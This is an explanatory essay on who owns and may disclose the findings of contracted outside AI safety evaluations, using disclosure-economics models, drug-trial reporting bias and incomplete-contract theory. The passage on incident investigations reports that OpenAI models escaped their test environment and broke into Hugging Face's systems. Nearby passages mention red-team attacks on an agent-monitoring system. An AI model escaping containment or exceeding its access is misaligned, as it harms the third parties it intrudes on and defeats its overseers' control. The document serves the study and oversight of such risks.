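# Ownership and Disclosure Incentives in Contracted AI Safety Research

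## What outside safety research is and what its contracts cover

Outside safety research is work by people who are not on an AI company's staff to learn whether its models are dangerous and whether its safeguards work. A *developer* is a company that builds frontier models, the most capable of their time. A *contractor* is any outside organisation that does safety research under a paid or unpaid agreement with a developer or a funder. An *evaluator* is a contractor that tests a model or assesses a developer's safety practices.

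Suppose a developer gives an evaluator access to a model three weeks before its release. In the second week, the evaluator's staff find that the model, after some coaxing, gives detailed help with a kind of cyberattack that the developer expects it to refuse. They report this to the developer's safety team, who promise to look into it, but the release date does not change. The staff now want to tell a government institute, another evaluator with access to the same model, or the public. To learn whether they may, they would first check the agreement their employer signed. It was signed before testing began, so its drafters did not know what the tests would find. Statutes sometimes affect the answer too.

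### Kinds of outside work

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides third-party assessment by purpose. An outsider may confirm the developer's own tests, examine the model by different methods, or supply skills the developer lacks. The Forum says this describes what its members do or have considered doing, since no technical standards exist yet. For questions of contract, it is more useful to divide the work by what the outsider handles and what the work produces.

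A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as how long a software task it can finish alone, and usually takes place shortly before release. The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. These evaluations normally need the developer's cooperation. METR lists 22 assessments from March 2023 to September 2026 and marks 19 of them as partnerships with a company. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone could download, so METR could test them without first agreeing on terms with the developers.

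In a methodology review, the reviewer reads the developer's test designs, without running new tests, and assesses whether they measure what they are supposed to measure. For example, the reviewer might ask whether a hacking exercise shows real offensive skill or only an ability to solve puzzles. This requires little access, but as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, it cannot catch errors that arise in running the tests. A reviewer can also assess the developer's whole argument, from evidence to conclusion. METR (2026) did this for the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with automated AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that a staff survey had too small a sample and questions too coarse to reveal much about risk. For an earlier review of this type, METR drew on unredacted internal documents,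 written answers and interviews with key employees, so a contractor can hold a good deal of confidential material without ever using a model.

In expert probing, specialists try to break the model's safeguards. For example, a chemist may know a notation for a compound that the filters miss. Results depend heavily on who does the probing, so a weak team's failure to break the safeguards is little evidence that they work.

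Developers also commission benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The closest match in the Frontier Model Forum's account is the tailored evaluation that outside experts design for a developer's internal use. The contractor delivers a reusable test rather than findings about a model. The developer has a fair reason to keep the benchmark private, because it loses its value once its answers leak into training data, but keeping it private also prevents anyone else from running it on a rival's model.

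In embedded evaluation, the newest form of outside safety research, evaluators work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. They can inspect live systems, read internal documents and question staff. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the first such exercise at a frontier developer took place in March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Updates* record a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and published in October 2026.

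An incident investigation examines something that has already gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to study how the agents had behaved. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they planned to stay two days but stayed six. Charnock and colleagues point out that the investigators could not query the model involved. In such investigations, the developer holds nearly all the evidence and has the most to lose from the report.

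Grant-funded alignment research, which looks for ways to make models pursue the goals people intend for them, differs somewhat from other outside safety research. A foundation, government or developer funds a line of work, and the recipient often has wide freedom over method and may need access only to a public model. The output is typically a technique, dataset or paper rather than a judgement on one company's product, so disputes are more likely to be about who may reuse the work than about who may hear about it.

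### Who takes part and what they want

Developers want independent support for their safety claims, expertise their own staff lack, and the reputation that comes from submitting to scrutiny. They weigh these benefits against the risk that trade secrets leak or that evaluators find something embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues point out that, under voluntary schemes, developers that give evaluators access take on reputational and legal risks that other developers avoid.

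Nonprofit evaluators mostly want evidence they can publish. METR says its mission is to discover and publish evidence about what advanced AI can do, what risks follow and how well the countermeasures work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one of Anthropic's risk reports. But these organisations need access that only developers can grant, so even a nonprofit with no interest in fees has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

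Commercial evaluators want fees and further contracts. Anthropic has engaged one such firm, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Commercial evaluators also have to protect their reputations, since a client gains little from the approval of a firm that nobody believes. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report. When a firm's client is also its main source of work, how far concern for its reputation restrains it also depends on how it is paid.

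Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the European AI Office want evidence to base policy on and methods they can apply themselves. They also buy and fund outside work. The AI Security Institute supports METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

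Philanthropic funders want to reduce risk, and they can pay for work that no developer would commission. The sums have become large for such a small field. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. With donor funding, researchers don't rely on the developer for money, but the developer still controls what they can access. Donor funding also creates conflicts of interest when donors have ties to the industry, and METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

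Legislators, customers and the public rely on what these groups report, but they usually take no part in negotiations between a developer and an evaluator. The contract reflects their interest in a full account only if one of the parties insists on it.

### Five terms that matter

The terms on *scope and access* set what the evaluator may examine and with what resources. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to evaluate it, and find that evaluators often get little of any of the three. If a question falls outside the scope, the evaluator doesn't investigate it, so there is no finding to suppress.

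*Ownership* concerns the work product, meaning everything the contractor makes or discovers under the agreement, including data, code, reports and findings. The parties can assign all of it to the developer, leave it with the contractor or split it. If the developer owns it, a licence-back may let the contractor keep using it for stated purposes, such as further research.

*Confidentiality* terms, often in a separate non-disclosure agreement, set out what the contractor must keep secret, which can include the existence of the engagement. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it only by codename.

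Publication terms determine who has final say over what is published. A right of approval lets the developer block a text until it consents, while a redaction right lets it only remove specified kinds of information. The two rights differ less if the parties define confidential information broadly, since at least one contract that Reuters has seen forbids publishing such information without the developer's consent.

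*Payment* terms cover who pays, how much and on what conditions. Payment may come in kind, as computing power or free tokens (the units of text by which developers bill for model use). METR accepts these, although it takes no money for risk assessments. Payment is contingent when it depends on what the research finds or how well the client's product does.

A reader can learn little from any one of these terms alone, because an evaluator with complete freedom to publish may have seen very little, while another may have agreed to stay silent in exchange for extensive access.

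### Copyright, patents and trade secrets

Owning test results often does not confer the right to talk about them, because "intellectual property" covers several kinds of right that work differently.

Copyright protects expression, such as the wording of a report, the code that runs a test, or the text of a benchmark's questions. It stops others from copying that expression but does not cover the facts or ideas expressed. A patent protects an invention, such as a new technical method for monitoring AI agents. The inventor must disclose how the invention works and in return may exclude others from using it, generally until twenty years after filing. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others do not know it, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Protection requires no registration and has no fixed term, but it ends once the information becomes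 public, and the holder has no trade secret claim against someone who works out the same information independently.

A typical result is that a model completed 14 of 40 attack tasks. This is a fact, not an invention, so patent law doesn't protect it. Copyright covers the paragraph that reports it, but anyone free to use the number can put it in a new sentence. That leaves secrecy, either through trade secret law or, more simply, through the contract's confidentiality terms, which can bind a contractor even where a court would not recognise a trade secret.

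An evaluator can therefore own the copyright in its report and still have no right to disclose the test results in it. Unlike the other forms of protection, secrecy is also lost once the information is published. A developer can publish a patented method and keep the patent, but if a test result leaks, a court may award damages and still cannot make the result secret again. This gives developers good reason to press for control before publication rather than rely on remedies afterwards.

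The companies' worry about disclosure is sometimes legitimate. A precise account of how a safeguard fails can help an attacker, and an evaluator on site may overhear information that is irrelevant to safety but very valuable to a competitor. But trade secrets and safety findings overlap. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. A rule that protects trade secrets but lets researchers disclose safety findings would therefore work only if someone could reliably tell the two apart.

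### From informal pilots to employee-level access

In the first half of 2023, METR, then a team called ARC Evals within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. METR later corrected observers who took this work for an audit, describing the projects as research collaborations or informal pilots of what an audit might involve. It did not claim to have provided meaningful oversight. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of the work. METR had no right or responsibility to disclose its findings outside the labs, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would inform deployment decisions.

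The team's access to GPT-4 also fell short. It could not fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. It also did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better than the versions the team had tested.

METR had no right to disclose, so a worrying result could have gone no further than the developer. It also had no duty to report to outsiders, so they could not infer from its silence that it had found nothing.

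Even this limited access seems to have lapsed for a time. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, METR appeared to have had no special access after those pilots, and other evaluators appeared to have little access before deployment.

By late 2026, METR had much greater access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a risk assessment that used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with nonpublic information about how the companies used them. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, in October six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic could make redactions but could not veto findings. The METR employees could not access customer data,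 legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Other evaluators had much less access. SecureBio was in the lowest of Anthropic's three planned tiers, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

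## What counts as a complete finding, and why some go unreported

In the earlier example, the evaluator's staff had to check their agreement before they could tell anyone else about the cyberattack result. A right to publish only helps once there is a finding to report, and the agreement also affects whether an evaluator can make a discovery like this at all, whether its staff have time to follow it up, and how they word it for the client.

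A report is *complete* to the degree that the people who rely on it learn what the evaluator found, what it did not examine and what someone withheld. No evaluation examines everything, and some details should stay secret, so a report can be complete without containing every transcript, as long as readers know where the gaps are and roughly what is in them. Completeness also depends on the audience. If a government institute gets the full account and the public gets a two-line summary, the reporting may be complete for the institute but badly incomplete for everyone else.

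### Four points of loss

The finding may be lost before testing begins, when the parties settle scope and access. If the developer had offered four days of ordinary queries to a version of the model with all its filters on, the evaluator might have seen only refusals and accurately reported them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls it a false negative when evaluators do not detect a dangerous capability that exists. The paper notes that a released model's guardrails can hide what it is able to do, and that query limits can prevent statistically significant results. The UK's AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but, as the paper observes, does not specify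 what that means in practice.

An evaluator may also notice something and not pursue it. For example, a staff member might see the model produce one working fragment of attack code among hundreds of refusals. To learn whether it matters, she would need three more days, more computing power and perhaps a change to the agreed scope, so she makes a note and moves on. She has only a lead at this point, so nobody has suppressed a finding. This is probably the hardest kind of loss to detect, since the only trace may be a line in one person's notes. An evaluator that hopes for another contract has an extra reason not to look too closely, but outsiders would find it difficult to distinguish this from sensible use of limited time.

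If the staff do pursue the lead, they tell the client, but the evaluator may soften the wording. For example, "The model completed the attack in 14 of 40 attempts" might become "under sustained pressure, the model sometimes gave responses that warrant monitoring". Both sentences are true, but an executive deciding whether to delay a release would probably react to them differently. The evaluator can also play down the result by moving it to an appendix, or by mentioning it on a call and leaving it out of the written report.

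A finding can still be lost at the last stage, publication. Even if the developer receives a clear account, outsiders never see it if the developer refuses permission to publish, the evaluator never asks for permission, or neither party planned to publish.

These losses compound. If four in five important findings (an invented figure) survived each of the four points, about 41 in 100 would reach outside readers. Guaranteeing publication would raise that to about 51. The earlier losses are also harder to see, because comparing the evaluator's final report with the published version reveals only what was lost between the two.

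### Incompleteness, falsehood and stated withholding

The developer could handle the cyberattack result in at least three ways when it reports to the public. It could write that the model refused all requests for help with attacks, which is false. It could describe the evaluator's biology tests, which went well, and not mention cyberattacks. That account would be true but incomplete. Or it could write that the evaluator found a weakness in the safeguards against one kind of cyberattack, that the developer and a government institute have the details, and that it is leaving them out because they would help attackers.

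Readers of the third version know less than the evaluator does, but they know what they are missing and can ask the institute about it. Readers of the second version may end up with the same mistaken belief as readers of the first, although nobody has lied to them. A rule against false statements therefore addresses the first version but not the second. Economists who study disclosure also distinguish false statements from silence, and some of them count a seller who stays silent as truthful.

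A statement that information was withheld can be too vague to help. "We have removed confidential information" might refer to the name of an internal server or to the most alarming result in the report. Such a statement makes an account more complete only if readers learn from it what type of information was removed, why, and whether the removal affects the conclusions.

### A practical standard

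The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which belongs to the federal industry department ISED, has proposed what evaluators should share, in a post for an international network of government AI institutes. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends transparency as the default and sets five minimum requirements:

- the intent of the evaluation, and the contexts of use to which it applies
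- the methodology, meaning what the evaluator measured and how
- the model or system tested, with its version and settings
- caveats and limitations, including statistical uncertainty
- any potential conflicts of interest, including the evaluator's relationship with the developer

The fourth item requires quantified uncertainty, not just a general warning that results may vary. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may not be better. The interval for the 14 successes in 40 attack attempts would run from about 22% to 50%. A report that gave only the 35% success rate would be accurate, but readers could not tell that the true rate could plausibly be as high as 50%.

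ISED also gives examples of what evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with dangerous content, insights from adversarial testing that would help malicious actors, and test questions that could leak into training data. None of these examples involves commercial secrecy or embarrassment. Under ISED, the public should get enough detail to understand the result but not enough to enable misuse, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more under controls, and developers may need full details of a vulnerability to fix it. Even when evaluators withhold a dataset, ISED says they should explain how they built and validated it.

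Of the four points of loss, the list best addresses scope and wording. An evaluator that states its methods, the version it tested and its caveats gives readers a fair idea of what it could have missed. The list doesn't include naming dropped leads, stating whether the client requested changes, or announcing an engagement that ends without a report. It is also guidance, so it doesn't override a contract that forbids a disclosure the list recommends.

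### Why silence should be bad news

Two economists argued in 1981 that a developer will often publish a poor result even if no rule compels it to, because readers would otherwise assume something worse. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He may tell them as little as he likes but may not lie. If he announces "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have announced "at least seven" and charged more. If he stays silent, they conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best by stating the true number.

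The apple example also works with a safety score from 0 to 100, where a high score is good for the developer and everyone knows that each developer has received one. If readers took silence to mean an average score of 50, every developer with a higher score would publish. The silent developers would then average 25, and once readers realised this, those with scores between 25 and 50 would publish too. The average for silence would drop to 12.5, and so on down to zero, where a developer gains nothing by hiding its score. Economists call this unravelling.

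Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result without going through the steps. The owner of a result can always disclose it exactly, and will do something else only if that leaves readers with an estimate at least as high as the truth. Readers' estimates are therefore never too low. But readers who reason correctly are right on average, so their estimates can't be too high in some cases without being too low in others. Their estimates must therefore be correct every time.

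The argument assumes that readers know the report exists and draw the sceptical conclusion when they don't see it, that the owner cannot lie, and that disclosure costs nothing. Grossman contrasts claims that anyone can check easily, such as the weight of a diamond, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our model is safe" resembles the doctor's claim, while "The evaluator gave our model 62 on this test" is closer to the claim about the diamond, provided the evaluator is free to correct the number in public.

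Milgrom also considers buyers who can take in only some of the data. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports the most favourable items, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the worst item he reported. A developer that summarises five of twenty tests in a release document is in a similar position to the salesman. Readers who know that there were twenty tests can discount the summary, but readers who think there were only five will treat it as complete.

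### How bad results hide behind innocent silence

Milgrom's main model in effect lets buyers verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested that one could instead assume buyers don't know how much data the salesman has, but did not explore this. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. He replied to the unravelling argument that investors cannot be sure the manager has any information to disclose. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the model in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Because investors can't tell whether silent managers know nothing or have bad news, managers disclose only part of what they know.

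A simple example shows how much can stay hidden. Suppose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and with probability *p* there is no report to publish, perhaps because the evaluator ran out of time. Readers know *p*, but when nothing is published they can't tell whether a report exists. Models without a report are as likely to be good as bad, so their scores average 50. If there is a report, its owner either publishes the true score or stays silent, whichever makes readers think better of the model.

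The owner publishes if the score is higher than the estimate readers would form from silence. That estimate is therefore the cut-off. Write it as *s* on a scale from 0 to 1. Silence can arise in two ways. With probability *p* no report exists, and these cases average 1/2. With probability (1 − *p*)*s* a report exists but its score is below the cut-off, and these cases average *s*/2. The readers' estimate is the weighted average of the two, and it must equal *s*:

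*s* = [*p* × 1/2 + (1 − *p*)*s* × *s*/2] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives (1 − *p*)*s*² + 2*ps* − *p* = 0. The positive solution is *s* = (√*p* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), which simplifies to √*p*/(1 + √*p*). On the original scale, the owner withholds every score below 100 × √*p*/(1 + √*p*).

At *p* = 0.25 the cut-off is 33.3, so a third of existing reports stay hidden. In a quarter of all cases the owner is silent because there is no report, and in another quarter (a third of the remaining three quarters) because the owner is hiding one. The cases with no report average 50 and those with a hidden report average 16.7, so together they average 33.3, which confirms the cut-off. Other values of *p* give the following results.

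| Chance that there is nothing to publish | Owner withholds scores below | Share of all cases that end in silence | Share of silences that hide a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 16.7 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 33.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 44.4 | 80% | 20% |

Even if only one case in a hundred has an innocent explanation, that creates enough doubt for owners to hide the worst 9% of scores. The cut-off for hiding a score is always below 50, so an owner in this model never hides an above-average result.

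Unexplained confidentiality raises *p*. If a non-disclosure agreement conceals the engagement itself, outsiders who hear nothing can't tell whether anyone tested the model. The same is true when an evaluator has no right to disclose, as with METR in its 2023 pilots. But a developer can usually waive confidentiality that exists for its own benefit, so readers shouldn't accept "our contract does not allow it" as an innocent explanation for the developer's silence.

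Poor access may raise *p* as well. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. He announces high quality when he finds it and stays silent when he finds low quality, so buyers can't tell whether his silence means low quality or an inconclusive test. A developer that allows only four days of testing will have more genuinely inconclusive evaluations, which makes it easier to pass off a bad result as one of them.

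A public register of engagements lowers *p*. Evaluators would record the model, scope and expected completion date of each engagement before testing, and later record whether they had finished. Readers would then know when a report existed and could treat an owner's failure to publish it as bad news, even if they had no right to see it. The register would have to be nearly comprehensive, though, because in the table, reducing *p* from 25% to 4% only halves the share of reports that owners hide.

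A register also helps less when publishing a report harms its owner. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* presents Dye's model alongside one by Verrecchia that includes this harm. Suppose scores are spread evenly as before, everyone knows that a report exists, and the owner loses the equivalent of *c* points by publishing it, for example because a competitor learns something useful. If owners withhold scores below *t*, readers value an unpublished report at *t*/2. An owner with a score of exactly *t* does equally well by publishing or withholding, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2 and the cut-off is 2*c*. A loss of 10 points therefore keeps every score below 20 hidden, although readers know that all the reports exist. Letting the developer remove the details that cause the loss and publish the rest would help more here.

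### Evidence from drug trials

Testing these ideas requires access to unpublished results. Drug regulation provides that access, because companies that want approval in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to support their application. They specify their methods in advance and later submit the results, good or bad.

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. To find a journal article on each trial, they searched databases and the reference lists of review articles, and contacted the companies, if necessary by certified letter with a deadline. Where they found an article, they compared its apparent main result with the FDA's judgement.

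| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read the journals would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%. Each drug did beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined its trials, but the journals made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did.

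This resembles what Dye's model predicts, since good results came out and most others did not. But Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unfavourable trials or journals had rejected them, and journals that preferred positive results would produce much the same pattern even if owners were not being strategic. Doctors may also have been less suspicious than the readers in the model. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, recall that researchers and clinicians once had little awareness of the problem. If readers don't treat a missing result as a warning, owners can hide bad results even when anyone can find out that the trials took place.

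The third difficulty is that the models allow an owner only to publish the truth or stay silent, but 11 trials with disappointing results on the outcome chosen in advance were published as positive. Their articles presented a favourable result as the main one. Nine omitted the disappointing result, and two gave it less prominence. Readers could not have detected this loss by softening without the FDA's file.

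Later work suggests that softening played a larger part than the original count indicates. Turner and colleagues excluded articles that covered several trials, and acknowledged that some of their "unpublished" trials had therefore appeared in print. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 32 of the 74 trials had no article of their own, but only nine of these were completely unpublished. The other 23 appeared in articles that pooled several trials, and most of those articles did not examine whether the drug worked better than placebo.

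*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examines how 105 antidepressant trials were reported. The FDA considered 52 of them negative or questionable, and 25 of those were published. Ten of the 25 appeared positive in print because outcomes were omitted or switched. Of the remaining 15, five had abstracts that still concluded that the treatment was effective.

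Reporting bias also occurs outside antidepressant research, although antidepressants may be a bad case. *Reporting bias in medical research* documents examples across 40 medical conditions and about 50 treatments. Among the drugs in the 2008 study, the share of trials with unpublished results ranged from none for fluoxetine to 67% for bupropion, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*.

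### What changed after public registration

The FDA had always known about these trials, so the important change was making them public. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 a committee of medical journal editors announced that its members would publish only trials registered in advance, and the following year registrations rose by 73% in five months. In 2007 Congress required registration for many trials and called for a public database of results.

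The 2022 study repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, covering 30 trials and 13,747 patients. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive and 15 negative. All the positive trials were published in agreement with the FDA's judgement, as were seven of the negative ones (47%). Of the other eight negative trials, six were unpublished and two appeared only in a favourable pooled article. For the older drugs, 11% of negative trials were published in agreement with the FDA (four of 37, since the 2022 study classifies one trial differently).

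In the study's list, all 22 trials with a registry identifier were published in some form, and the six unpublished trials had no identifier. This is consistent with registration making it harder to justify leaving a trial unpublished. But five of the six tested a single drug, vilazodone, so the pattern may reflect one company's habits rather than registration. The two pooled trials did have identifiers, which suggests that registration is better at preventing nonpublication than at preventing flattering reports.

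Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to conclude that the policy changes played a major role, but they note that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have produced much of the improvement anyway. Enforcement of the 2007 law was weak, with more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected. The sample is also small, and a company's decisions about its own trials are probably not independent. Registers look promising, but it is unclear from this evidence how much of the change they caused.

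### Where the comparison with AI fails

Turner and colleagues could count missing trials because the FDA held a file they could check the journals against. Nobody has published a comparable file of outside AI evaluations. METR lists its own assessments, but its list doesn't show how many engagements other evaluators undertook or how many ended without a report. The share of AI findings that go unreported is therefore unknown, and using the antidepressant figures as an estimate would be a mistake.

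A drug trial also has a main outcome that its sponsor fixes in advance, which is why the 2008 study could identify articles that had switched it. Some AI evaluations use fixed tasks and could set a main outcome in the same way. Expert probing and embedded work can't do this as fully, because good evaluators change course when they notice something odd. For such work, a register could record the scope, access and dates, but not which result should lead the report.

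Good and bad news are also harder to tell apart in AI than in drug research. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to beat placebo. An AI developer may be pleased to announce that its model can find software vulnerabilities, because customers will pay for that skill, but reluctant to announce that the safeguards around it failed. Developers will therefore publish some alarming findings for commercial reasons. The antidepressant comparison concerned efficacy, which is closer to the results a developer would advertise than to the safety failures it would rather not disclose.

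Publishing a safeguard failure before the developer has fixed it could help people misuse the AI model, so some withholding is right. A failed antidepressant trial carries no such risk, so there is little reason to withhold its result. Delay also matters more for AI findings, because the model in a report that appears two years late may no longer be in use, whereas a drug trial published that late can still inform doctors who prescribe the drug.

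## Who owns the results

Grossman, Milgrom and Dye each start with someone who already has a result and ask whether he will disclose it. In outside safety research, before any results exist, the developer and the contractor agree in their contract on who will own them. That decision affects how hard each of them works as well as what they publish.

### Why gaps in a contract make ownership important

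Ownership of the results matters mainly because the parties cannot list every possible finding in advance and agree what should happen to each one. The evaluator that found the cyberattack weakness could have agreed with the developer that any success rate above 20% would be reported to a government institute within five days. But to write that clause, they would have had to think of this kind of attack, choose the threshold, and define success precisely enough for a court to apply. They would also have needed a clause for every other surprise, including kinds of misbehaviour that no earlier model had shown.

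Economists call a contract with such gaps incomplete. Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 economics prize with Bengt Holmström, developed the theory of these contracts from the mid-1980s with several co-authors, including Sanford Grossman of the apple example. According to the Nobel Prize's *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016), the main idea is that a contract that cannot specify what the parties should do must instead specify who decides when they disagree. The right to decide whatever the contract leaves open is called the *residual control right*, and in this branch of economics, owning something means having that right over it.

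The right also affects what people do before any disagreement arises. Whoever has it can expect a better deal once the work has produced something, and so has more reason to invest in it, while the other party has less. The Nobel Prize page gives the example of an invention that needs a particular machine and a distribution channel. If innovation is the hardest activity to write a contract for, the inventor should perhaps own both, even if she knows little about production or distribution, because she needs the bargaining power more than the others.

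### Aghion and Tirole's model

*The Management of Innovation* (Aghion and Tirole, 1994) applied this approach to research and development. In its model, a research unit and a customer can both contribute to an innovation that neither can describe in advance. In outside safety research, the contractor contributes careful testing and a willingness to follow up odd results. The client, usually a developer, contributes access, documents, computing power and its engineers' time. A contract can require some of these contributions, but it can't easily require curiosity from the contractor or helpfulness from the engineers.

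An example with invented figures shows how ownership matters. Suppose the contractor is looking for a better safeguard, which would be worth 100 to the client. The contractor chooses an effort *e*, the client chooses an effort *E*, and the probability of success is *e* + *E*. Effort costs the contractor 100*e*² and the client 100*E*², so each equal increase in effort costs more than the last.

If the contractor owns the safeguard, the client has to buy the right to use it. Suppose they bargain and split the 100 from a success equally, so each gets 50. The contractor then chooses *e* to maximise 50(*e* + *E*) − 100*e*². Extra effort brings in 50 and costs 200*e* per unit, so the contractor stops at *e* = 0.25. The client does the same calculation and chooses *E* = 0.25. The probability of success is 0.5, which makes the expected value 50. Each party spends 6.25 on effort, and the remaining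 surplus is 37.5, or 18.75 each.

If the client owns the safeguard, it can use it without paying the contractor anything more. The contractor therefore gains nothing from success and chooses *e* = 0. The client keeps the full 100, so it maximises 100*E* − 100*E*² and chooses *E* = 0.5. The probability of success is still 0.5, but one large effort costs more than two moderate ones. The client's effort costs 25, which leaves a surplus of only 25.

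If the parties could write effort into the contract, each would choose 0.5, success would be certain, and the surplus would be 50. Neither arrangement achieves this, but contractor ownership comes closer, so one might expect the parties to choose it.

The client, however, gets 25 as owner and only 18.75 if the contractor owns, so it will give up ownership only if the contractor pays it at least 6.25 up front. The contractor would gain 18.75 from ownership, so any price between 6.25 and 18.75 would leave both better off. If the contractor doesn't have 6.25 in cash, though, the client keeps ownership and the parties together lose 12.5 of surplus. Promising the client a larger share of the proceeds does not solve the problem. In this example the probability of success is 0.5 however they divide the 100, so the client does best by keeping all of it.

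Contractor ownership is not always better either. Suppose effort costs the contractor 500*e*², perhaps because it doesn't know the client's systems well. It would then choose only *e* = 0.05, even if it owned the results.

| Contractor's cost | Owner | *e* | *E* | Probability of success | Client's gain | Contractor's gain | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100*e*² | Contractor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 37.5 |
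| 100*e*² | Client | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 500*e*² | Contractor | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 8.75 | 13.75 | 22.5 |
| 500*e*² | Client | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

With these figures, client ownership is better when the contractor's cost exceeds 300*e*². The party whose effort does more good for its cost should own the result, but a contractor without money may not get ownership even when it should.

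Some evidence supports the part about money. *The Control of Strategic Alliances* (Merges and Lerner, 1997) examined 200 contracts between biotechnology firms and their partners, and found that the smaller party had more control rights when its finances were healthier. The published version, *The Control of Technology Alliances* (Lerner and Merges, 1998), reports the same pattern for research firms. This fits the theory, but a firm with more money may also have better science or other offers, either of which would help it negotiate. The 1997 working paper's evidence on how control varies with project stage fits the theory less well.

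A laboratory experiment avoids some of these difficulties. In *The Management of Innovation* (2017), which takes its title from the 1994 paper, 576 participants played research units and customers. Ownership affected their investments and how they divided the revenue, much as the theory predicts. But communication reduced the problem of customers refusing to give up ownership to partners without cash. An evaluator that can explain why it needs certain rights may therefore do better than the theory suggests. However, a developer with a legal department and a product launch to protect negotiates differently from a participant in an experiment.

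Outside funding helps evaluators keep ownership of their results mainly because it lets them turn down contracts whose terms they dislike. METR's $71 million in commitments therefore matters for what it can publish as well as how many people it can hire, and small evaluators have nothing comparable.

### Findings that cost their owner money

In Aghion and Tirole's model, both parties want the innovation to exist. A safety finding, by contrast, may reduce the client's profits, and most of the people it would benefit may not be parties to the contract.

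Suppose an evaluator has found a serious weakness in a model. If the finding were published, the developer would lose 30 in delayed sales, the evaluator would gain 10 in reputation, and outsiders would avoid harm worth 100, for a net benefit of 80. If the developer owns the finding, it won't publish it, because the evaluator would pay at most 10 for permission to publish.

Giving ownership to the evaluator does not necessarily change this. The developer would pay up to 30 for silence, and an evaluator that cares only about its own income would accept anything above 10. They might settle on 20. The outsiders would have paid more than that to learn about the weakness, but they don't know there is anything to bid for. In this case, contractor ownership lets the evaluator sell its silence to the developer.

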